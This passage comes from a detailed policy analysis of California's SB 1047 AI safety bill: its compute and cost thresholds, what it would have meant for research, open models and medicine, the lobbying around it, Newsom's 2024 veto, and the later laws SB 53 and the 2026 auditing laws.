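The June change to the first row replaced an "or" with an "and". Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that this "severely weakens" the bill, because a model now had to be both large and expensive to be covered. It was probably the most valuable amendment for researchers, because it removed the clause that could have covered cheap models.

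Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors, explained the August changes as a response to industry, academics and open-source developers (Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*). One change was relevant to research in a way that few people discussed. The June text required developers of covered models to sell access at a uniform, published price. It let operators of computing clusters, but not model developers, give academics a discount. The August text dropped the uniform pricing requirement, so a company could have offered a university cheap access to its best model.

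Calvin overstated the bill's provision for CalCompute, which he described as moving to the University of California to support academic and open-source research. Under the final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a 14-member consortium was to write a plan for the cluster by January 2026, and even that depended on money in a later budget. Opponents therefore had some reason to call it a feasibility study.

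### The two thresholds and the falling price of computing

The California Legislature's final text covered a newly trained model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency could have changed the number of operations but not the bill's dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation.

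Wiener's office had estimated that 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, or a dollar for every 10^18 operations. At that price the two conditions are equivalent, and lowering the operations threshold would have had no effect, because any smaller model would still have cost too little to be covered. If computing was more expensive than that, the agency could have extended the bill to some smaller models, but never to one that cost less than $100 million. This largely answers Andrew Ng's fear that an unelected board would extend the bill to small teams.

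The think tanks had objected that falling costs would make the dollar threshold arbitrary, since a competitor could train an equally dangerous model a few months later and escape the bill. That objection still applied to the final text. It is a fair criticism of the bill as a safety law, and it resembles the governor's later complaint about judging models by size and cost. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had accepted that legislators might have to revisit the dollar figure if cheap models of this size turned out to be dangerous. But the objection is a poor argument that the bill would have deprived society of research or medicines, because as long as computing kept getting cheaper, the dollar threshold could only exempt more models.

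SB 1047 had no separate threshold for biological models, even though biological weapons were among the first harms on its list. A protein model had to meet the same computing and cost thresholds as a chatbot before the bill covered it. President Biden's executive order, by contrast, had a second, much lower reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as proteins and DNA.

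### How large the models were

People usually estimate the computing used to train a language model by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, then by six. *UberWeb* (2026) uses this approximation to compare open models. The factor is six because, for each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to improve the parameter.

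The largest open-weight general model of summer 2024 was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, according to the description of Llama 3 in *AdditiveLLM* (2025). The calculation is therefore:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 operations

(3.6 × 10^25) ÷ 10^26 = 0.36

Llama 3.1 used a little over a third of the bill's computing threshold, and at the price Wiener's office assumed, that computing cost about $36 million. In June the Assembly committee had estimated that the most advanced models used roughly a tenth of the threshold, so Llama 3.1 came closer to it than legislators might have expected. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI models, estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was the first to pass 10^26, in February 2025.

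Biology models were much smaller. The figures for them in this table are rough, and the ones for groups of models are upper limits.

| Model | Training operations | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (general language model) | 3.6 × 10^25 | 36% |
| Largest biology models, the class of ESM3 and Evo 2 | up to about 10^24 | about 1% |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B (proteins) | 6 × 10^23 | 0.6% |
| Largest specialised protein models, the class of AlphaFold 2 and 3 | up to about 10^23 | about 0.1% |

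The limit of 10^24 operations comes from Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, which covers 1,196 models, most of them specific to biology. Only a small share of the models have a compute estimate, and those estimates run from 10^17 to 10^24 operations. Epoch AI found that the top protein language models, which learn from sequences much as a chatbot learns from text, use about ten times as much computing as the top specialised models. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a specialised model.

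Evo 2, a model that reads and writes DNA, is far below the threshold. It has 40 billion parameters, so by the same approximation, its developers would have had to train it on more than 400 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

Epoch AI found in *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* that the computing used for such models had been growing eight- to tenfold a year. At that rate, a successor to xTrimoPGLM-100B would have passed the 10^26 threshold by about the end of 2025. Growth was slower, and the largest biology models Epoch AI found in its later survey were still around 10^24. Epoch AI thinks a shortage of good data holds biology models back more than a shortage of computing does.

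Epoch AI also admits that it knows little about the models drug companies build for their own use. A company that spent over $100 million on computing for such a model could have had duties under SB 1047. But it would not have been a small laboratory, and nobody in the debate pointed to such a project.

### A university that trains a protein model

A Californian university might want to train a model as large as xTrimoPGLM-100B, which researchers at Tsinghua University and the biotech company BioMap trained in 2023. That model has 100 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens of protein data. At roughly six operations per parameter per token, training took about 6 × 10^23 operations, which matches Epoch AI's estimate.

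At a dollar per 10^18 operations, the computing would cost about $600,000. Epoch AI's survey implies a higher price, since it puts a run of 10^24 operations in the "high millions of dollars". Even at that price, the university would spend less than a tenth of the bill's $100 million threshold, and its run would use less than 1/160 of the operations needed to meet the bill's computing threshold.

The original team used 768 Nvidia A100 chips from 18 January to 30 June. At the same pace, those chips would have needed about 74 years to perform 10^26 operations. The university would also need about 167 trillion tokens of protein data to reach the threshold with a model of this size, but public databases hold roughly seven billion distinct protein sequences, which at a few hundred amino acids each comes to perhaps two trillion tokens.

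The university would therefore have had no duties under SB 1047 when it trained the model, published it or let others modify it. But an American company training the same model would have had to report to the federal government, because the model was well over the executive order's biology threshold.

A public university might have been exempt even if it had trained a covered model. The bill placed its duties on a "person", which it defined as an individual, one of several kinds of business or association, or "any other nongovernmental organization". Stanford, which is private, clearly fits. The University of California might not, because it is part of the state, though a court could still have counted it as a corporation, which the definition also includes. This wording gave Fei-Fei Li less reason for her worry about how the bill would affect a better-funded public sector.

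Indirect coverage wouldn't have mattered much to this university either. About one in five models in Epoch AI's survey started from an existing model, and the most common starting point by far was ESM-2, a family of protein models from Meta. The largest ESM-2 model used less computing than xTrimoPGLM-100B. A company could have kept publishing models like it without any duties under the bill, so most protein research did not depend on what happened to the largest chatbots.

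### A start-up that fine-tunes a model for clinical trials

Medical work with text, by contrast, often starts from a general language model. For example, a start-up that wants to match patients with clinical trials might fine-tune an open-weight model on trial documents and patient records.

If the start-up had used Llama 3.1 405B, the amount it spent on fine-tuning would not have mattered. The $10 million rule applied only to someone who fine-tuned a covered model, and Llama 3.1 was not one.

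Suppose instead that a company later publishes a model with the same number of parameters but trained on 45 trillion tokens. Training it takes about 1.1 × 10^26 operations and, at the 2024 price, costs $109 million, so the model is covered. The start-up fine-tunes it on a billion tokens of medical text, which takes about 2.4 × 10^21 operations and costs roughly $2,400. Salaries and data would cost far more but did not count under the bill, so the start-up has no duties.

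A start-up fine-tuning Llama 3.1 would have had to train it on about 4 trillion tokens to spend $10 million on computing. At 2024 prices, that money bought only 10^25 operations, a third of what the fine-tuning rule required. The start-up would have counted as a developer only after spending about $30 million and training on more than 12 trillion tokens, nearly as much text as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 originally. The $10 million figure would have started to matter only if computing became three times cheaper.

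Calvin adds that other people's fine-tuning did not count. If a hospital group had adapted the model before the start-up downloaded it, the start-up's total would still have started at zero.

If the start-up did spend $40 million on fine-tuning, it would become the developer of a new covered model and would need a safety protocol, protection against theft, tests and a yearly outside audit. These requirements would be a serious burden for a young company, but one that could spend $40 million on a single fine-tuning run could probably afford an auditor.

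The tests would have covered weapons, cyberattacks and similar catastrophes, not whether the model chose the right trial. A bad match that harmed one patient would not have been a critical harm. But the final definition included mass casualties caused by a model acting with little human supervision, if a person who did the same would have committed a crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. A system that put thousands of patients on a dangerous drug without a doctor's involvement might have met that definition.

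### A company deciding whether to publish a covered model

The start-up had no duties at ordinary levels of spending, but it could fine-tune the model only because another company had published it. The final text would have required that company, before release, to assess whether the model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place, including against harm from derivatives. The company could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

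If the tests find little danger, even after testers fine-tune the model to bring out its most harmful abilities, the company can publish it. Its records would also help in court, because AGORA's copy of the text lists the quality of a developer's protocol and investigation among the evidence of reasonable care. This is what the sponsors meant when they said developers could still open-source a covered model.

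Suppose instead that the model can help someone make a pathogen, but a filter blocks dangerous answers. The company can run the filter on its own servers but can't make people who download the model use it. It may then be lawful to sell access but not to publish the parameters. The clinical-trial start-up could buy access, but a hospital that refuses to send patient records to another company would have to use an older or smaller open model.

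The company could also try to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model. The developers of Evo 2 and of the open version of ESM3 did this by leaving certain viral and other pathogen-related sequences out of the training data. Both models were far below SB 1047's threshold, so a bill like it would not have required this. Leaving out the data makes a model less useful to scientists who study those viruses, and the protection is limited because someone with the right data can fine-tune the ability back in. If the bill had led companies to filter large general models in the same way, antiviral and vaccine research would have been among the fields most likely to suffer.

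An August amendment made this worry a little stronger. The bill did not hold developers responsible for harm from information that was already public, but the final text counted information as public only if an ordinary person could reasonably find it. Calvin gave the example of a model that combines obscure virology papers into instructions for a biological weapon, which would not be exempt, but a vaccine laboratory would also want a model that can make sense of such papers.

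The company's hardest problem is what other people will do to its model. In June the Assembly committee's staff noted that GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, according to a leak they considered roughly right. OpenAI said that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens. Yet the original developer would remain responsible for the model until someone had retrained it with nearly a third of the computing power used to train it originally. The staff doubted that any developer could guarantee safety across that range of retraining, writing, "It is not clear that this is possible."

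The final text required reasonable care, a much weaker standard than a guarantee. But the $10 million rule did not solve the problem the staff had identified, because the company that published the model was still responsible for modifications that cost less than that.

The final wording may also have exempted the publisher, because it defined a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. On a literal reading, a copy altered for $5,000 was neither a covered model nor a derivative, so the duties did not cover it. This was almost certainly a drafting mistake, since the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* treats any modified version as a derivative. A careful lawyer would not have relied on the literal reading, because the bill directed courts to interpret its provisions liberally and separately required developers to test for the effects of later modifications.

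Another August amendment gave the publisher more reliable protection. Calvin explains that if a criminal could have built an equally dangerous model without the company's help, the company had not materially enabled the harm. This would have helped most when similar open models were already available, and least when a company published a model well ahead of the rest.

The fines alone would probably not have stopped a company from releasing a model. For a model that cost $109 million in computing to train, the maximum fine was about $11 million for a first violation and $33 million for a later one, and fines would have applied only after harm or an imminent threat. Damages after a catastrophe could have been far larger, but a company could already face those under ordinary negligence law.

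The bill therefore gave companies a strong reason to keep a model private if its test results were alarming, as Wiener intended, but little new reason if they were reassuring. The critics' prediction depends on harmless models with inconclusive results. A cautious company might well have withheld such a model, depriving researchers of it without improving safety. Nobody on either side estimated how often that would happen.

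### The floor letter of 23 August

The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies made the indirect argument in a *Floor Alert*, a letter sent to legislators on 23 August, five days before the Assembly voted. The *Floor Alert* states in a heading that SB 1047 "is not limited to large developers" and that its impact "will flow downstream". The heading was wrong about who had duties under the bill, since nearly everyone the letter goes on to mention had none, but it was a reasonable prediction of who would feel the effects.

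The Chamber wrote that start-ups would lose the chance to build on the newest models. It argued that liability would stop companies from open-sourcing large models, which would hurt "researchers, independent labs, and academics applying models to solve some of society's biggest challenges".

The letter exaggerates that liability. It compares a model's developer to an engine designer who must guarantee that nobody will ever build a dangerous car around the engine, and is automatically liable if somebody does. The final text required no such guarantee and imposed no automatic liability. The Chamber also complained that critical harms included automated phishing campaigns, without mentioning that such a campaign would have had to cause mass casualties or damage on the scale of $500 million. And it quoted a rule about customers who intend to "deploy" a covered model, although the committee had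 changed that word to "train" in June.

The Chamber's best example was a third party who fine-tunes a model on weapons data that the original developer never used. If the fine-tuning cost less than $10 million, the third party would not have become a developer under the bill, and the company that published the model might have had to defend the release in court. The Chamber asked whether releasing a model could ever count as reasonable if the developer could not rule out such fine-tuning. The answer was probably yes, because negligence law does not normally require people to eliminate every risk, but no court had yet applied that standard to the release of an AI model.

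The letter names no research project that needed an open model above the threshold, and it does not mention medicine. The Chamber also complained that the bill would not cover "less costly and more efficient AI models". If so, researchers could have kept using them. Few laboratories could afford to run anything larger on their own machines.

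## September 2024: the appeals to the governor and the veto

After the Senate's final vote on 29 August, Newsom had until 30 September to sign or veto SB 1047. If he did neither, it would become law, as Lazzaro (2024) explained in *California Governor’s desk overflows with AI bills as state leads the charge*.

The trade groups mostly told the governor what they had told legislators. SIIA (2024) and its allies wrote that the bill would damage innovation, the state's economy and national security. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) objected to "unrealistic guarantees" and kill switches, although the final bill required no guarantee and no kill switch inside a downloaded model. But an open letter from founders and researchers drew a few medical warnings, including two from people who ran health or biotech companies.

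### The open letter and its health messages

The *Open Letter* asking for a veto lists 228 signatories, though four names appear twice. It is dated 16 September 2023, evidently an error for 2024, since the bill did not exist in 2023. The organisers collected names and comments through a web form, so the signers supplied their own job titles. Some signers, including people from Andreessen Horowitz, Chamber of Progress and Context Fund, had been campaigning for months.

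In their short letter, the organisers wrote that the bill "would stifle open-source AI development" and have a chilling effect on investment and small businesses. They praised California's academic research but did not predict that the bill would harm it, and they did not mention medicine.

Eighty-eight messages to the governor appear below the letter, but 12 are empty placeholders. Of the other 76, four touch on health, 17 concern open models, and more than 40 are about innovation, start-ups or the competitiveness of California or the United States. Some messages belong to more than one group.

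Cole Roberts, the head of Tulip Trials, wrote the strongest of the four health messages. He said his company built AI for health care and "would not be able to do our work without open source AI". He wrote that the bill would end that opportunity and slow down "life-saving treatments" for millions of people.

Unlike the trade groups that wrote about Alzheimer's, Roberts was describing his own business, so his account is good evidence that at least one health company depended on open models. But every open model he could have been using in September 2024 was below the bill's threshold, so the bill could not have taken it away. His company would have suffered only if it later needed a larger open model, the bill led a developer to keep that model private, and neither an older model nor paid access would do instead. He named no model or treatment, so nobody can check how likely that was.

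But his claim about delay is more plausible than most. If Tulip Trials worked on clinical trials, as its name suggests, better software might have brought treatments to patients sooner, because trials take up much of the time before a drug is approved.

Gabriel Warshauer-Baker, co-founder of the biotech start-up Dragonase, wrote that his company was "dependent on progress in AI" and asked Newsom not to halt that progress. He did not mention open models. If he meant models of proteins or DNA, even the largest used about 1 percent of the computing needed to reach the bill's threshold. If he meant general language models, the bill would have let developers keep training and selling them, with tests and safeguards.

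The other two health messages are vaguer. Ron Williams, who runs the software company Kindo, listed medicine with farming and space as fields that would suffer from "regulating how much math" people could use. The bill set no limit on computing. Paul Reuter, who is self-employed, wrote that modern technology can cure diseases and that regulation slows useful products.

Troy Astorino, a co-founder of PicnicHealth, wrote about open models and investment rather than medicine. He thought competitive open-weight models made it more likely that AI's power would be available to everyone.

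The messages about open models were generally better argued. Siddhartha Jain, a research scientist at Nvidia, said that the open-source community relies on models that large organisations have trained, and that the bill would make publishing them "far too risky". Wiener never fully answered this indirect argument. Joseph Gonzalez, a Berkeley professor, added that AI research, including safety research, needs open models.

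William Wang, a professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara, wrote that the bill would divert resources from the university's core academic programmes. He did not explain how, and the bill did not require universities to spend anything.

Jeffrey Quesnelle wrote that Nous Research, the AI company he founded, had begun moving its offices out of California because of the bill. The move shows that at least one company took the bill seriously enough to act before Newsom decided, though it did not deprive science of any models.

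### The appeals to sign

On 9 September around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement supporting the bill. According to Axios, they wrote that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, such as wider access to biological weapons. They called it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such dangers and adopt reasonable safeguards.

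Opponents had called the bill's requirements impractical since March, so it matters that people who had worked at these companies disagreed. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, and their current employees had little to gain by contradicting them. The statement is weaker evidence about open models, because a company may be able to test a model well and still not know whether a court would consider it reasonable to publish the parameters.

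Some doctors disagreed with Roberts. They joined a virtual press conference that Wiener held on 17 September to urge Newsom to sign the bill, according to the National Organization for Women's *In Dreamforce ‘stunt,’ Newsom signs AI bills to rein in election misinformation*.

A week later, more than 125 people from film and television also asked Newsom to sign the bill. Their letter, quoted in *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill* (Lovely, 2024), praised the "dazzling potential of AI to be used for good" before turning to its risks. The signers had no special knowledge of what the bill would do to research, but several were political allies of Newsom, and the director J.J. Abrams had donated $32,400 to his 2022 campaign.

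The Center for AI Policy, Public Citizen and three other groups addressed the warnings more directly in a letter to Newsom, *Governor Newsom Must Support SB 1047* (2024). They wrote that the bill was aimed at companies spending over $100 million on training a model, and that the shutdown requirement would not deter people from using open-source technology. They were right about the shutdown requirement, since it no longer applied to downloaded copies.

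The bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, reported over 4,000 calls to the governor's office in September and over 7,000 petition signatures in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). They also listed start-ups that supported the bill, including Notion and Imbue, so the founders who signed the open letter did not speak for every start-up. The call and signature totals are much larger than 228, but they are no better evidence of whether Meta would have stopped publishing its models.

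### Anthropic's letter

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, was the only large developer to send Newsom a list of the bill's advantages and disadvantages. In an earlier letter, it had refused to support the bill as written and had proposed changes. Wiener adopted many of them in August but rejected others. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that it was not certain of this.

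The first benefit Anthropic listed was honesty. Several leading developers had already written safety protocols, but some had not, and nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its protocol or its test results. SB 1047 would have required every covered developer to have a protocol and tell the truth about it. Anthropic saw "very little downside" in this requirement.

The second benefit was deterrence. The bill would have made clear that a developer could share responsibility for foreseeable misuse of its model, and would have linked the developer's liability to the quality of its protocol, giving companies a reason to write protocols that worked. The third benefit was scientific, because the same incentive would have pushed companies to study how to measure and reduce risks as well as how to make models more powerful.

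Anthropic's remaining concerns were mostly about enforcement before any harm had occurred. The attorney general could still seek an injunction over any part of the bill. A state agency would set binding rules for auditors, who would have to judge whether a company had taken "reasonable care". If the state handled this badly, audits might focus less on safety. Anthropic also disliked the short deadlines for reporting incidents and thought some people might abuse the whistleblower protections. It still expected the burdens to be manageable if officials used their powers carefully.

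Anthropic said the cost of compliance was feasible for companies like itself and that the amendments had greatly reduced its earlier worry about innovation. This is useful evidence from a company that would have had to comply, but it would be more useful if Anthropic published its models' parameters instead of selling access to them. Academics worried most that companies would decide not to publish models. That would not have affected Anthropic, and its list of costs does not include it. Anthropic did not discuss medical research either.

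In the letter, Anthropic also partly blamed the bill's supporters for SB 1047 attracting so much opposition. It thought they had underrated the need to avoid collateral damage "until very late in the process". The amendments support this, since the June and August changes removed several provisions that had given researchers and open-source developers legitimate reasons to worry.

Anthropic's letter to Newsom was balanced enough that both sides could quote it. The sponsors reported that Anthropic considered the bill "good on balance" but left out the company's doubts. Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, wrote that the company had declined to explicitly support or oppose the bill, which is closer to what Anthropic told Newsom.

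### Newsom's public remarks

Newsom first discussed the bill at length on 17 September, at a conference held by the software company Salesforce. He said he was worried about its "outsized impact" and about a "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community". The second concern matched the warning about open models, though he gave no example of a model that a developer might withhold.

He also said of California's lead in the industry, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024). He called some of the other AI bills on his desk "more surgical" and said he was trying to separate demonstrable risks from hypothetical ones. "I can't solve for everything," he added, in a passage Lovely quotes.

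Newsom asked for proof of the risks, but his worry about open source was also hypothetical. Nobody had shown him a model that a company had withheld because of SB 1047, partly because the bill was not yet law. Its supporters faced the same difficulty, since they were warning about models that did not yet exist.

The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) describes Newsom listening backstage while two leaders in the field argued over the bill. Days before the veto, he said that with a bill like this "it depends on who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they were. He may have been joking, but the remark is a good reason not to assume he had settled on one argument.

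### The reasons in the veto message

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) did not mention medicine, disease, health care or open models, although he had said twelve days earlier that the bill might chill open-source development. He credited research and education institutions with helping California lead in AI but did not claim that SB 1047 would damage them.

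Newsom did warn in general terms that the bill could mean lost benefits. He wrote that it risked "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good", and near the end he warned against "unnecessarily thwarting the promise of this technology". The public good could include medical progress, but also many other things, and Newsom gave no example. Anyone who cites the veto as official support for the warning about lost cures is therefore adding a claim he did not make.

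Newsom spent more of his veto message on which models the bill covered. He complained that by "focusing only on the most expensive and large-scale models", the bill might give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models could prove just as dangerous or more so.

The bill's supporters had used this same feature to reassure people who feared that the bill would reach too far, but Newsom objected that it did not reach far enough. When the bill passed, Senator Wiener's office promised that it would cover "only the most powerful AI systems". Bengio and colleagues had told Newsom in August that only the largest start-ups could afford a covered model.

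Newsom's complaint has some substance, since the drug-discovery system that proposed chemical weapons was a small, specialised program. But this is a reason to pass a second law for such programs, and less obviously a reason to reject a law for large ones. It would justify rejection if the harm from a false sense of security outweighed the law's benefits, but he offered no evidence of that.

Acting on his complaint would also have made the warnings about medicine more realistic. Unlike SB 1047, a law that covered small, specialised models because they might be dangerous could have applied to university laboratories that design proteins and companies that search for new drugs.

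The same is true of his other main objection, that the bill ignored whether a system was used in "high-risk environments", made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. All three apply in hospitals, so rules based on Newsom's criteria would probably have placed some duties on hospitals and on companies like Tulip Trials, whereas SB 1047 placed its duties on the developers of large models.

Newsom had just signed two laws of this kind, which the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) lists among 17 AI bills from the previous month. AB 3030 requires certain health care providers to tell patients when generative AI has written a message about their clinical information. SB 1120 restricts how health insurers use AI to decide whether care is necessary and bars the software from replacing a health care provider's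 decision. Both laws are narrow and may well be sensible, but they regulate medical AI far more directly than SB 1047 would have.

Newsom also wrote that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. This is partly right, because a covered model would have needed the same tests whether people used it to plan holidays or to study viruses. But the developer would have done the testing, and a customer who used the model for something simple would have had no duties. It would also be hard to set the tests for a general model by use, because the developer does not know in advance what people will ask it to do and cannot stop them once it has published the parameters.

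Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and that companies must adopt safety protocols. He objected that the bill was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do and how they were developing, and he asked experts including Fei-Fei Li to help produce one.

### Explanations and reactions

Supporters of the bill doubted that Newsom had given his real reasons. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, went through the veto message line by line and concluded that Newsom would have been even more likely to veto a stricter bill. He suggested that Newsom was worried about the effect on industry, had given in to lobbying or was thinking of a presidential campaign. He also noted that Newsom had first worried about the bill's effect on small developers, then complained that it exempted them.

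These two positions are easier to reconcile than Mowshowitz acknowledged. A law can fail to cover dangerous small models and still discourage a large company from publishing a harmless big one. But he was probably right that covering smaller models would not have won Newsom's signature, since it would have increased the burden on innovation that Newsom complained about.

None of this shows what caused the veto. Google and Facebook spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying in California in the first half of 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times, but that also covered dozens of other policies. Technology executives had given large sums to Newsom's campaigns, and so had some of the Hollywood figures who wanted him to sign. He had heard warnings about start-ups, national security, open models and, from a few signers of the open letter, treatments, but his veto is not evidence that any of those warnings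 was correct.

The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* called the veto a setback for the oversight of companies whose decisions affect public safety. Wiener summarised Newsom's criticisms as being that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far", and said he would have welcomed them while there was still time to change the bill. The complaint is fair, because the bill had been restricted to very large models since February and the legislature had amended it ten times.

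Wiener also called it "patently absurd" to imply that the bill had no basis in empirical evidence. He had some evidence, but he overstated his case, because nobody had shown that danger began at 10^26 operations.

The sponsors blamed the technology industry's money and influence for the veto. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice rejected the idea that California had to choose between safety and innovation. Andrew Ng, who had opposed the bill all summer, wrote "We won!" in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*. He thought open source had come closer to "taking a major blow" than many people realised.

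With the veto, researchers also lost the prospect of CalCompute, a computing cluster that the bill proposed but that had not yet been built.

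## After the veto: later laws, open models and medical AI to December 2026

SB 1047 never took effect, so nobody can observe whether it would have held back research, open models or cures. Developers have kept publishing open models since the veto, but that does not show which of them the bill would have stopped. The nearest evidence is California's experience with a weaker law, SB 53, and information that has since become available about the size of leading models and their use in medicine.

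### The expert group's report

The group that Newsom convened after the veto published its final report on 17 June 2025. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, Carnegie Endowment president Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. The report recommended what it called "trust, but verify", in which companies design their own safety practices but disclose them so that others can check. It did not endorse any bill, according to Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*.

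The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) reprinted parts of the report in its analysis of SB 53. The report advised legislators to focus on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what people already face from older tools such as search engines. It also advised against relying on a single threshold, and recommended that the state be able to change what a threshold measures as well as its value.

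In 2024, Lofgren had seen little evidence of catastrophic harm. The group wrote that evidence of models helping novices with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons had grown even between its draft in March 2025 and its final report in June. It cited AI companies' own test results, which were better evidence than the forecasts Wiener had relied on a year earlier but were not independent.

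### What SB 53 requires

Wiener based his next bill, SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), on some of the group's recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The act's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), again list "advances in medicine" among the benefits of AI.

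| Subject | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing | Over 10^26 operations, at any cost |
| Developers | Same duties for all | Full duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue; lighter duties for the rest |
| Release | Tests and safeguards first; no release if an unreasonable risk remained | Published safety framework and a report on each model; no ban on release |
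| Copies altered by others | Reasonable care against critical harm | No separate duty |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No such duty |
| Outside audits | Yearly | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million |
| CalCompute | Plan by January 2026, if funded | Plan by January 2027, if funded |

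Under SB 53, a company that publishes a model's parameters has "deployed" the model and must publish a report on it. But the company does not have to guard against what other people do to their copies, and Wiener's office said the law created no new liability for harm caused by AI. The opponents' best argument in 2024 was that companies would be afraid to publish models if they were responsible for other people's modifications. SB 53 removes most of the legal basis for that fear.

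The law does require a large developer to follow its own safety framework. If a company chose to promise in its framework never to publish a model with certain abilities, publishing one could break the law.

The main provision behind the health sector's worry about sudden shutdowns also disappeared. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed making developers disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control. The committee's September list of what a framework must contain omits even that duty.

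In one respect SB 53, which Li's own group helped shape, reaches further than SB 1047 did. It has no minimum training cost, so a run of 10^26 operations counts however cheap computing becomes. A small start-up above that threshold would mostly have to publish simple facts, such as the model's release date and languages, and report serious incidents. But Li had warned about the effect on universities, and Stanford takes in far more than $500 million a year, so it could face the full duties if it ever trained such a model.

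The veto also delayed the deadline for the CalCompute plan by a year, so academics had to wait longer for a public computing cluster.

### Who changed their minds

Anthropic, which had said only that SB 1047's benefits "likely" outweighed its costs, supported SB 53. Two of SB 1047's three sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, sponsored the new bill with the Secure AI Project. Stuart Russell also backed it, as did Andreas Stuhlmüller, whose company Elicit makes software for searching scientific papers.

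Chamber of Progress, which had warned about Alzheimer's in 2024, still opposed the bill in September 2025. The California Chamber of Commerce and the technology association TechNet had moved to "oppose unless amended". The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments.

Those amendments conceded a lot to opponents by removing a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raising the revenue threshold for the full duties from $100 million to $500 million. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that the bill was weakened after lobbying by the technology industry. The Reason Foundation, in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, approved of the result but thought the definition of a frontier model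 needed improvement.

Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 is hard to reconcile with his veto message. He had complained that SB 1047 covered only the largest models and ignored whether people used them in risky settings. SB 53 has the same threshold of 10^26 operations, applies its main duties to fewer companies, and also ignores where a model is used. The big difference is that it requires less of developers. This fits Mowshowitz's suspicion in 2024 that the governor had cared more about the burden on industry than about the smaller models SB 1047 left out.

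### The laws of September 2026

Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 sets criteria for organisations the state can designate to assess AI systems. AB 1405 creates a register of auditors by January 2029 and from then on bars unregistered auditors from carrying out certain audits, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, supported both. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared California would end up with its own standards while national and international ones were still developing.

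As Xinhua describes them, the two California laws regulate AI auditors and set up a system for checking compliance with other state laws, although CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* makes them sound like a return to SB 1047's yearly audits. Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law requiring major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports. New York also has a frontier law, so it will be difficult to isolate how California's affects what companies release.

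Other new laws affect medicine and biology much more directly. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists a law that protects doctors' right to use their own judgement when using AI or another clinical tool, and a requirement that developers of such tools take reasonable steps to reduce bias. AB 1864 requires gene synthesis companies, which make DNA to order, to verify their customers and check what they send out.

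In 2024, Lofgren and Eshoo had asked for something like AB 1864 when they argued that the country should control the physical tools for making weapons. A vaccine laboratory would have had no duties under SB 1047, but AB 1864 may well affect it because it probably orders DNA.

### Open models since 2025

California companies have continued to publish open-weight models. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026, three months after SB 53 took effect.

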